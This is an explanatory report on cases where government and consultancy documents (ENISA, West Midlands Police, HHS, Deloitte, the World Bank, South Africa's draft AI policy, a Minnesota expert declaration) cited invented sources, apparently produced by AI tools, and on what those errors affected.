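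### Invented addresses and dead links

heise online calls the 26 footnotes incorrect but does not say how many cited something invented and how many merely had broken links. A journalist who posts as hatr and interviewed one of the researchers wrote that five percent of the links ended in a 404, the error a website returns when it has no page at an address. Since 26 out of 492 is 5.3%, the 26 are probably all the links that failed, for whatever reason. Some may have worked when ENISA's staff collected them.

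At least one of the footnote links looks invented. It was supposed to lead to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, and its address contained the name "APT29". Other companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard and follows its own naming system strictly. If Microsoft had moved or deleted a real page, the old address would probably have contained Microsoft's name for the group. A language model generating a plausible address could easily produce the more common name.

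A footnote with an invented address may still refer to a real source. Microsoft may well have published the cited information on a different page, and the claim it supports could be sound. ENISA told *Der Spiegel* that "human errors" had occurred and that staff had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". That could be true, because a chatbot asked to tidy a page of text writes the whole page out again, including the links, and can change an address. Topaz's chatbot added a whole reference while polishing his commentary. But a model that had supplied the sources in the first place could have left the same dead links.

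Many of the survey's main figures do not depend on the footnotes. For example, ENISA's analysts calculated from their own collection of incidents that phishing (tricking people with false messages) accounted for about 60% of initial intrusions. Other claims need an outside source, such as the claim that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a list of the claims that the 26 footnotes supported.

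Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether the errors spread. *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (Paganini, 2025) summarised the survey on a security news site within days of its release. *7 Things We Learned from the EU's Cybersecurity Threat Landscape 2050 [sic] Report* (Semgrep, 2025), a blog post by a software security company, did the same at the end of October. In 2026 the Council of the EU cited the survey as a whole in a document on AI and cybersecurity. No company, official or later report is known to have cited a passage that depended on one of the faulty footnotes.

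### What ENISA corrected

ENISA was more open with *Der Spiegel* than with its own readers. It told the magazine that the work had "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. In the log at the back of the survey, the entries for December 2025 and January 2026 read only "References edited". The researchers had also found problems in a second report, apparently the one on public administration that ENISA (2025) had published on 6 November. In a notice dated 9 January 2026, the agency said it had corrected "some broken links and typos" in that report. It did not mention AI or identify the changed footnotes in either the log or the notice, so anyone who relied on the original versions cannot tell which claims to check again.

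The agency then changed its rules, adopting an AI policy in April (ENISA, 2026) that requires a person to check every public report, including its references and footnotes, before publication. Staff must always acknowledge their use of AI. They may use it for literature reviews and help with a first draft, but not to write significant portions of a public document. They must also keep a record of their prompts where applicable, which would make it much easier to trace how an error got in.

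The next edition of the survey, published in September, states that AI helped only with collecting and processing data and that all references were accessible at the time of publication (ENISA, 2026). Accessibility is a low standard, because an accessible page may not support the claim it is cited for. Checking for it would still have exposed any link that was already dead when the 2025 edition came out.

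### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in a European competition. Maccabi's supporters could not attend. Three weeks earlier, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, the city council's safety advisory group had advised Aston Villa to give them no tickets.

The police stated in a written report to the group for a further meeting on 24 October that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. The Home Secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the police's evidence. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee from the force traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant,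 and called it "an AI hallucination".

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told Cooke that the force used no AI to prepare the report. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he also told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI." He said that an officer had searched the football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" for earlier matches. The following week he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot and that he had only recently learned this. If the rest of his account was right, the officer used a match invented by a chatbot after finding nothing in the police systems.

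The police cited no source for the match, so it was a hallucinated fact rather than a fabricated source. It had authority because it appeared in a police report.

### What the match contributed to the ban

The advisory group settled on its advice on 16 October, eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report. It had heard oral briefings on 7 and 16 October, and Cooke reviewed recordings of both. He judged the first materially accurate apart from one remark about burning flags, and found none of the written report's new errors in the second. The police therefore cannot have given the group the false match as a reason for the ban.

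The inaccuracies might have influenced the police themselves. Cooke writes that the commanders would have had them in mind when choosing what to recommend. The West Ham match could have been among them only if the officer had already run the Copilot search by then.

The match could also have helped keep the ban in place. After strong public criticism, the group arranged to meet again on 24 October for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. But the sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, contains no allegation of disorder. Other errors in the report were much more damaging to the supporters, and concerned Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder around a match against Ajax.

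| Police claim about Amsterdam | What Cooke's inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian activists |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver |
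| Fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributes none of these errors to AI. Some may come from an online call with Dutch commanders on 1 October, which nobody recorded. The British participant made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and disposed of the originals.

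The police also had grounds that did not depend on the fans' record. They expected large protests over events in the Middle East, and a terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue on 2 October had raised tensions further. Cooke concludes that the force based its assessment on the likelihood of protest as well as on football violence. He found no evidence of antisemitism, but he found confirmation bias, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted what they already believed. Local Government Lawyer's *Councillors should be barred from sitting on Safety Advisory Groups* reports that the Home Affairs Committee thought the police had selected evidence to justify the ban. Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports that the committee could not rule out political pressure.

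The ban would almost certainly have gone ahead without Copilot, though many accounts suggest otherwise. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) has a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that says the police used Copilot to draft the report and that the false information "led to" the ban. Cooke's evidence shows only that they used it for a search, and the advice came before that search.

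The false match did more harm to the police than to the supporters, because nobody could explain it away as a difference of interpretation. On the day Cooke's letter appeared, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford. She said no home secretary had made such a statement about a police chief for two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Guildford later stepped down. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reported in September that he and three others were still under investigation for gross misconduct.

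### George's argument about security

Both cases help test George's argument that invented sources are especially dangerous in security work because decisions are quick, appeals can't reverse them, and the subjects are often obscure.

These reports were not written for the kind of security decision that has to be made quickly. ENISA's survey came out in October and covered a period that had ended in June. In its methodology, ENISA (2025) describes the purpose of such work as situational awareness and anticipating future difficulties. The police report was more urgent, but there were 13 days between the meeting and the match, and looking up a European fixture takes a minute. The officer who wrote the report was under more time pressure, with at most eight days.

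Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA built to analyse publicly available material, is a better example of the risk George has in mind. Thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies use it, and the CIA's chief technology officer has cautioned that current models still hallucinate. An invention could therefore get into an urgent assessment, though this doesn't show that one has. George also cites an experiment in which five language models tended to escalate simulated crises. That is a reason not to let models make military decisions, but it has little to do with false sources.

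The Birmingham ban did get something like the appeal that George says security assessments lack, because the advisory group met again to reconsider it from the beginning. The police wrote a longer report for that meeting, which made the evidence worse by adding the false match. Appeals work in court partly because the losing side has a strong incentive to check the other side's sources, and nobody at the meeting had that role. The police consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban, and anyone at Maccabi Tel Aviv could have told them that the club had not played West Ham.

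Later inquiries exposed the errors, but only after the match was over. George's point is therefore stronger as a claim about timing. Inspectors and parliamentary committees review the work of security institutions, but usually after a decision has taken effect. The delay mattered less with ENISA's survey, because readers could check the links themselves and no known decision depended on them.

Laboratory tests support her claim about obscure subjects, but these two cases don't illustrate it. Both errors survived because nobody checked the fixtures of a European football competition, which are easy to find, or the public page where Microsoft explains its names for hacking groups. The cases are weak evidence against George, though, because people are more likely to catch errors on familiar subjects. They might never notice an invented report on a little-known missile component.

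The same uncertainty applies to nuclear assessments, her most alarming example. She concedes that there is no public case, but this is only mildly reassuring because a case would probably stay secret. She also mentions that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't prevent a false source from appearing in the briefing those humans read.

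### Tradecraft and secrecy

Intelligence analysts handle doubtful information with methods they call tradecraft. They assess how reliable a source is, separate reported facts from their own judgement and have colleagues review the result. ENISA's analysts follow similar rules, using fixed expressions of probability and distinguishing a government's attribution of an attack from a private company's technical assessment. These rules help readers judge how far to trust a claim. George points out that institutions designed such systems on the assumption that people produce the knowledge. An analyst may therefore check a source for bias without checking that it exists.

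Some of the material in the written report never went through West Midlands Police's dedicated intelligence structure. The officer responsible for intelligence on the operation took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concludes that the force therefore failed to validate all the material it relied on. A trained intelligence officer might not have noticed the West Ham match, but would have had reason to ask where it came from.

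Secrecy protects against some of these errors. ENISA's policy forbids staff from putting EU classified information into AI tools, so a chatbot cannot garble those documents. A reader with clearance can also ask for the original of a secret report, which should be missing from the files if the report was invented. But Osiris works on public material, and analysts may use its output in an assessment that they then classify, which makes the public sources as hard for outsiders to check as the secret ones.

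ENISA marked its survey for unrestricted distribution, so researchers in Gelsenkirchen could click on the links. The police report was meant for a small group, but somebody leaked it. *The Sunday Times* then asked the Dutch police about details in the report, some of which they did not recognise. Cooke was especially concerned about how the police who produced the report had handled sensitive intelligence, some of which they should have redacted before giving it to the group. The leak made that failure more serious, but it also helped expose the exaggerations.

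### George's remedies

George proposes that governments check citations as routinely as they audit their accounts. Every reference in an AI-assisted report should lead to a credible source, and software could do much of the checking before publication. Academic publishers already share such a system, the STM Integrity Hub. This would have worked well for ENISA with little effort, since even a simple program can find a dead link. It would have missed the West Ham match, which had no reference to check. An audit would also have to cover unsourced claims, which take people much longer to check.

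She also wants research tools to draw on sources they have retrieved, link to them, and alert the user when they cannot find one. Retrieval probably reduces fabrication, but Cooke describes Copilot as a search tool that uses AI, and it still produced a non-existent match. The second half of her proposal would have helped more, because the user would have learned that Copilot had found no earlier match.

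Her third proposal is standards that reward people for disclosing their use of AI. Current incentives discourage disclosure, as ENISA found when its admission brought it mainly ridicule. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, called the affair "embarrassing". Disclosure also requires managers to know how their staff have used AI. If Guildford's letter is accurate, he could not have disclosed the use of Copilot in October because nobody had told him.

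Finally, George asks governments to pay for trained reviewers who can check sources and judge uncertainty, particularly for documents with serious consequences. West Midlands Police already employed people to validate intelligence, so the force also needed a rule that nobody could send out such a report until they had checked it. The inspectorate's final report in September 2026 moves toward such a rule by recommending that chief constables put "robust quality assurance checks" around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI, and that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used it. Those checks would cover the Copilot search, but they would cover the false claims about Amsterdam only if the police also applied them to work done without AI.

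## Government reports and the consultants who write them

On 22 May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in American children. The commission presented it as a "common scientific basis" for health policy. A week later the news site NOTUS reported seven faulty citations. According to Tuquero (2025), who examined the report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, four were to papers that do not exist and three misdescribed the findings of real papers.

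One invented paper was supposedly about the mental health and substance use of American teenagers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The report cited it as an article in a respected journal, *JAMA Pediatrics*, and gave an identifier. Tuquero searched for the title and found no such article. The identifier led to an error page, and the volume and issue led to a different article by other people.

The OpenAI marker left in some of the footnotes was "oaicite", which users have seen in ChatGPT's output. It is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find or format sources, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the report. It also doesn't show which references are false, because ChatGPT can attach the same marker to a real page.

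HealthDay's *Grants Spared for Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources* (2026) cites the *Washington Post*'s count of 522 footnotes in the first version, at least 21 of which led to dead pages. That is about 4%, slightly below the rate in ENISA's survey, and here too some of the pages may have moved.

### What changed in the children's health report

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not "negate the substance of the report". When reporters asked whether the authors had used AI, she referred them to Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), which did not reply to PolitiFact. By 30 May a revised version was online. Tuquero compared it with an archived copy and found that some claims had changed along with the references.

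| Subject | Original claim, with an invented source | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' mental health | 20–25% reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Cites a 2024 report from KFF, a health research organisation, which gives 21% and 17% |
| Drug advertising | Antidepressant advertisements listed vague symptoms and were linked to "inappropriate parental requests" | Advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of several kinds of psychiatric drug |
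| Asthma | Doctors overprescribe in "an estimated 25-40%" of mild cases | "There is evidence of overprescription" of oral corticosteroids in mild cases |

KFF's mental health figures fall within both of the original ranges. Whoever wrote the sentence may have seen real figures, or a language model could have produced typical numbers without drawing on any particular survey.

The revisions changed the report's claims, which correcting the format of a footnote would not have required. The sentence about advertising no longer mentions symptom lists or parents' requests, and it now relies on a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001. The asthma percentages are gone. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist whom the report had named as first author of the invented asthma paper, told NOTUS that the original claim was an "overgeneralization" of his research.

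### A grant programme that required proven methods

In June 2026 HHS cited non-existent papers again, this time in the conditions for a federal grant. The law set a minimum standard of evidence in this case.

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2009. Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026), a brief by organisations suing the department, sets out the rules. For 2026 Congress provided $101 million, to be spent on "medically accurate and age appropriate" programmes in two tiers:

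- Tier 1 receives about three quarters of the money. It pays for "replicating programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The evaluation must show an effect on teenage pregnancy or on risk factors for it.
- Tier 2 receives the rest and pays for developing and testing new approaches. A programme that proves effective there can move into Tier 1.

Congress provides a separate $35 million for abstinence education. For most of the programme's history, HHS kept a list of methods that qualified for Tier 1. It based the list on a review of the evidence, which the brief compares to expert peer review.

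On 23 June HHS announced a new competition for the money and did not mention that list. Applicants in both tiers now had to promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health". HHS claimed that girls who learn it "are much more likely to remain abstinent" than their "body-illiterate peers". Applicants also had to include abstinence education.

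Three days later HHS cancelled most of the existing grants, which still had about two years to run. NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump's Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* reports 53 cancellations out of 67 grants, worth roughly $68 million. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex education advocacy group SIECUS sued in July.

### The articles on body literacy

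HHS had cited seven articles on body literacy. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked them up and described the results in a sworn declaration, which Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) itemises. She found no trace of two of the articles and said they "appear to be completely made up". The citations for another three listed real authors, but the journals listed had never published the articles.

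Those three authors had published articles with similar titles, so HHS may have meant to cite those. But those articles would not have shown that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to abstain. One was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, and another was a review of family planning methods that rely on tracking fertility. Nobody challenged the remaining two citations.

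Talmor was working for one side, but anyone can repeat her search. HHS does not seem to have tried hard to defend the articles. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) says the government "hardly" defended the policy on its merits and instead promised that the full record would later show its reasoning. The plaintiffs are describing their opponent's case, so this may be ungenerous.

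The judge, Christopher Cooper, wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which HHS cited them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI. The three articles cited with the wrong journals resemble the chimeric references that İlter found in survey papers. A careless person might also mix up journals, but would be less likely to cite two articles that do not exist.

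Crosscheck argues that the false citations appear exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. The argument has some merit, since HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and Cooper concluded that the department would have struggled to fund body literacy under Tier 1 in earlier years.

But HHS gave no sources for several other new requirements, including one that grant recipients teach boys how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal" may affect brain development. Anyone deliberately inventing evidence wherever the law required it would have had a reason to invent some for these requirements too. The pattern looks more like somebody asked a chatbot for references to support one passage and didn't check them.

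Even genuine articles would have met the Tier 1 standard only if they evaluated a programme. A study could show that girls who know more about their bodies have sex later without giving schools a tested course to copy. The plaintiffs' witnesses knew of no rigorously tested programme centred on body literacy. An applicant could add the subject to a proven course, but researchers would not have tested the altered version. The lack of a tested programme mattered less for Tier 2, which exists to try out new ideas.

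### What the court ordered

On 19 August, Cooper barred HHS from implementing the new policy until he makes a final ruling (*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). A preliminary injunction pauses a policy without deciding who wins the case. To get one, the plaintiffs had to show, among other things, that they were likely to succeed.

Cooper thought the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious". The Administrative Procedure Act lets American courts overturn an agency's decision on that ground if the agency has not given a reasoned explanation for it. He accepted that HHS is "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views" on teenage pregnancy, including whether it is worth preventing, but thought it could not attach conditions to the grants that Congress had not intended or that it had failed to explain.

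The false citations were a small part of the judge's reasoning and appear on page 46 of his 61-page opinion. His main objection was that HHS had offered "no explanation or evidence" for requiring abstinence strategies everywhere, as quoted in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs, quotes him in its press release *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* as saying that unrebutted evidence showed abstinence-only teaching to be generally ineffective.

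HHS would therefore probably have lost even if its reference list had contained no invented sources. In October 2025 another judge in the same court had struck down similar conditions for the programme because HHS had given no reasoning or evidence for them. The plaintiffs' brief describes that ruling at some length and does not mention invented sources.

Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants "because of lingering uncertainty over the Court's power to order such relief". The uncertainty comes from the Tucker Act, which sends many contract claims against the government to the specialist Court of Federal Claims. HHS argued that the grant disputes belonged there. The plaintiffs replied that the grants were not contracts, because their main purpose was to reduce teenage pregnancy, not to buy something for the government. They added that, in any case, they were challenging the policy behind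 the cancellations.

The delay had consequences. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already announced ten layoffs. King County, in Washington State, had lost the funding for a study of a programme for young men in the legal and child welfare systems, three years into the work. On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold funds while the case continued. Georgetown Law's case page lists filings up to 16 September and no final ruling.

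The order does not mention the citations. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases, but Cooper imposed no penalty on HHS for citing invented studies and did not tell it to publish a correction.

### Mistakes in accounts of the ruling

Several accounts of the case got details wrong. HealthDay reported in its headline that the grants were "spared for now", but the 53 cancelled grants stayed cancelled. Langreo (2026) made that clear in the line under her headline, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*. A health worker who read only HealthDay might have expected a lost grant to return.

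Crosscheck writes that five of the seven articles "were not real", although its list shows two invented articles and three that had the wrong journals. It also quotes a sentence explaining how programmes move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 and attributes it to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, but the plaintiffs' brief attributes it to a 2020 decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states.

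An article about false citations therefore contains a false citation. The mistake does little harm, because the words are genuine and the brief gives the volume and page where a reader can find them.

### Deloitte's reports in Australia and Canada

Governments also buy reports from consulting firms, and may assume that the firm has checked its sources. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited one of his colleagues with a book she had not written.

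The review also quoted a Federal Court judgment, but the quoted passage does not appear in it. The case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, concerned Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The invented quotation could have done more damage than an invented title in the reference list, because officials reading a review of another automated welfare system had good reason to care what the court had said.

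In October Deloitte issued a revised version without the passage. It also disclosed, as the first version had not, that the work had involved GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, running on the department's Microsoft cloud account. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors, and the department said the recommendations were unchanged.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. Some later accounts mistakenly give the whole value of the contract as the refund, which makes the penalty look much heavier than it was, since Deloitte kept the earlier payments. The mistake is easy to make because news reports often mention the refund and the A$440,000 in the same sentence.

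Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem in Newfoundland and Labrador, the province whose education report cited a non-existent film. The provincial government paid the firm nearly C$1.6 million for a plan, published in May 2025, to recruit and keep health workers. In November a local news site, The Independent, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were to research that does not exist, and that some of these named real researchers. Deloitte said it stood by the plan's recommendations and had used AI for a small number of citations, but not to write the plan.

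Even with that explanation, readers still need to know what Deloitte based its findings on. If AI supplied the citations after Deloitte had reached those findings, the false papers cannot have misled Deloitte, but the cited research was never the basis for the findings either.

Consultants have made the same mistake in their own publications. KPMG withdrew a paper on AI agents after GPTZero reported problems with the paper's sources. GPTZero sells detection software and gains from such publicity, but that interest matters less here than it would if GPTZero had claimed that AI wrote the text, because readers can check the sources themselves.

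### The World Bank's report on obesity

In March 2025 the World Bank published a report on obesity and food systems in South Asia. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references* describes how errors in the report's references were found. Muhammad Azam, of Government College University Lahore, studies disreputable sports science journals. He read the reference list more closely after someone in a WhatsApp group for researchers pointed out that the report cited publications he already considered suspect.

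Retraction Watch then checked 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist. That is 9.5%, about five times the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for working papers on SSRN. Retraction Watch also looked for 32 of the 218 other sources, such as policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. Some of those may be real documents that have disappeared from the web, and it does not explain how it chose the 32, so the same rate may not apply to the rest.

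Three of the four authors work for the World Bank. None responded directly when Retraction Watch asked how the references got into the report, and the Bank did not answer a question about how it reviews reports. It removed the report and said it would republish it "with a note clearly describing any corrections". By then people had downloaded it 133 times.

### What a buyer can check

Officials may already have used a report by the time the consultant refunds the fee. A contract could instead require the consultant to disclose any AI tools before delivery and supply a link to or copy of every source, with the final payment due only after somebody has checked the references. Disclosure alone might have achieved little in the Australian case, because the model was running on the department's own account.

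Checking a few references at random will probably expose a report with many false references, but it can easily miss the problem in a report with only a few. Of the World Bank report's 148 academic references, 14 are false, so an official who checked 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false reference. The American children's health report has 522 footnotes and four known invented papers, and checking 20 of its footnotes would have only about a one in seven chance of including any of those papers.

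A buyer that wants to catch such rare errors has to check the whole list. Software can check it first, as long as people look up whatever it flags. Officials should also read the sources behind the main findings, because a title search would not have revealed that the children's health report misdescribed three real papers.

### Do the conclusions stand?

The White House, Deloitte and the Australian department all responded to the discoveries by saying that the substance or the recommendations had not changed. They have a point, because removing an invented source leaves a claim unsupported, but the claim can still be true.

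The defence works when the conclusion has other support, as ENISA's phishing figure did. Some conclusions depend more on values than on evidence. Cooper acknowledged that a government that wants to promote abstinence because it thinks teenagers should abstain does not need a study to hold that view.

It is weaker when the authors find a real source only afterwards, as they did for the figures on teenagers' mental health. Readers now have a reason to believe those figures, but someone who looks for a paper to support a finished sentence may stop at the first one that fits and miss papers that contradict it. Rudge made a similar objection to Deloitte's revision. In places it replaced a single false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

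At least one error in the children's health report affected its substance, although Leavitt said on 29 May that the errors did not. The version that Tuquero described the next day no longer included the asthma percentages. Those percentages gave a figure for how often doctors overprescribe to children, which is a matter of substance in a report on children's health.

It also fails where the law requires a decision to be based on evidence. American courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it had when it acted, so HHS could not justify its June policy simply by finding better studies in the autumn. It could still point to evidence that it had considered at the time but left out of the published notices, which is presumably what it meant by promising that the record would show its reasoning. Until it produces that evidence, the judge has only the notices to consider.

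Much of the value of some reports is in their references. The children's health report was supposed to give policymakers a scientific basis for their decisions, and the World Bank report summarised research for governments that might not have time to read it. An official who wants to use one finding from such a report needs to be able to trace it to its source, even if the report's overall message is right.

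An invented reference is also a reason to doubt the genuine ones near it, because whoever included it cannot have read the paper and may not have read the others. In both American cases, the investigators who found non-existent papers also found real ones that did not support the claims citing them. Authors who say their conclusions stand should recheck every source and publish a list of the claims that changed. The World Bank promised a note along these lines, and PolitiFact published a spreadsheet for the children's health report.

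## South Africa's draft AI policy and the debate on governing AI

Governments have also cited invented sources in documents about AI itself. On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* and gave the public until 10 June to comment. On 25 April the news site News24 reported that several articles in the reference list did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day.

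### How the false references came to light

News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) says that reporters went through all 67 references, concluded that at least six were made up, and named five of those.

| Title in the reference list (shortened) | Journal named | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI | *AI Policy Journal* | No evidence that the journal exists |
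| Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa | *South African Journal of Philosophy* | The managing editor said the journal never published it |
| Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa | *Journal of African Law* | The issue cited does not contain it |
| Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies | *AI & Society* | The editor-in-chief could not locate it |
| The Impact of AI on Social Justice | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | The managing editor said the journal never published it |

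The editors' answers are the best evidence, because editors know what their journals have published. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, also looked for three of the articles and found none. He then checked with an AI tool, which gave the same result, but this adds little evidence because chatbots also make mistakes about whether a paper exists.

In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle, who directs an organisation called Article One, also says there were at least six false references. It is unclear whether Article One or Damien Charlotin's checking software helped to find them, as News24 credits neither. Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving invented citations.

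The department first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" and did not affect the draft's substance or integrity. But SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes Malatsi as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility. Schutters' *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026) reports that he thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. In the same statement, he promised "consequence management" (a South African term for disciplinary action) for those responsible for drafting and quality control, and said the lapse proved the need for human oversight of AI.

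The department's draft proposed a rule that would have applied here, requiring institutions that use AI to name an official or entity accountable for it.

### Which proposals the references supported

The five false references did not support any particular proposal. The draft has 24 footnotes, all in the first 21 of its 86 pages, and none of them cites the five articles. Nearly all the footnotes support definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning.

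The proposals come later and have no citations. The department wanted to create seven institutions, including an AI Ethics Board, an ombudsperson to hear complaints about automated decisions, and an AI Insurance Superfund. The superfund would compensate people harmed by AI when it was hard to establish who was liable, much as the country's Road Accident Fund compensates crash victims. The department offered no research showing that such a fund would work. It also gave no source for its statement that AI would contribute about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

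The reference list made the draft look better researched than it was. Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions that companies, universities and others made during an earlier consultation. Only seven are journal articles about the ethics or governance of AI in Africa, and five of them are the ones News24 named. Somebody may have asked a chatbot for a bibliography to suit a finished text, as staff did in Tromsø, but the department has not confirmed this.

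The footnotes also need checking. One footnote on the draft's planning method cites a 2008 article by Inayatullah, but the reference list omits it and instead lists a 2023 article by him in a different journal. This may be a simple slip, but anyone who checked only the list would have missed it.

Schutters gives a different account of what the false references supported. He writes that they affected three of the draft's six "pillars", or policy areas, and that the department justified its category of high-risk AI with an invented 2024 paper by "Müller Schmidt". The published draft does not cite that paper, and it has no pillar called "Economic Transformation", his name for one of the three. He may have seen another version, or his article may be wrong. Someone who relied on the article would think the proposal to regulate AI by risk was based on an invented study, but the department cited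 no study for it.

### A redraft at least eleven months later

The formal withdrawal came much later than the announcement. Cabinet's approval became public on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), appeared on 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments on the draft.

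Malatsi appointed seven independent experts to review the draft, recommend changes and replace the flawed citations, as TechCentral (2026) reported in May. They could delete the five known false references, because no passage depends on them. Replacing them would mean looking for sources to suit existing text, which is probably how the problem began. The panel could do more good by looking for evidence on the seven institutions, but it only advises, and the department will write the new version.

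In June the department's internal investigation was still open and two officials were on precautionary suspension, according to ITWeb (2026). Such a suspension is not a finding of guilt. A TechCentral headline, "Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle", suggests that more than two officials may have been suspended.

Malatsi's later explanation of how the references got through is the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. But Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quotes him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust in the feedback" from the first draft onwards. Both remarks could be true if reviewers argued about the content and assumed that someone else had checked the sources.

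In May the department planned to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027. By the end of October the date had moved to March at the earliest, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Parliament's communications committee was already dissatisfied with the department's explanation in May, and in November it heard that officials had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. Its members are now considering a separate AI law, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

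The false references caused only part of this delay. The draft's timetable required the department to finish the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the department published the draft for comment. The move from January to March may also have had ordinary causes. But South Africa will now restart its consultation at least eleven months after the first attempt. The department now looks very unlikely to bring in the main requirements for high-risk AI during 2026/27, as it had intended.

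While the policy is delayed, South Africa has no formal national framework for AI. Existing laws still apply, including a data protection act with a section on automated decisions.

### An expert's evidence on deepfakes in Minnesota

An earlier American case shows more directly how invented sources can damage an argument for regulating AI. Minnesota makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) to influence an election. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended it.

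Ellison submitted a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford University professor who studies misinformation. In it, Hancock described the dangers of deepfakes, but he cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. One of the invented articles was supposedly about how deepfake videos influence political attitudes, which made it directly relevant to the state's case.

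Hancock said he had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. He had left notes in the text reminding himself to add citations, and the model apparently treated them as instructions and supplied citations. He stood by the substance of the declaration, and Ellison asked permission to file a corrected version.

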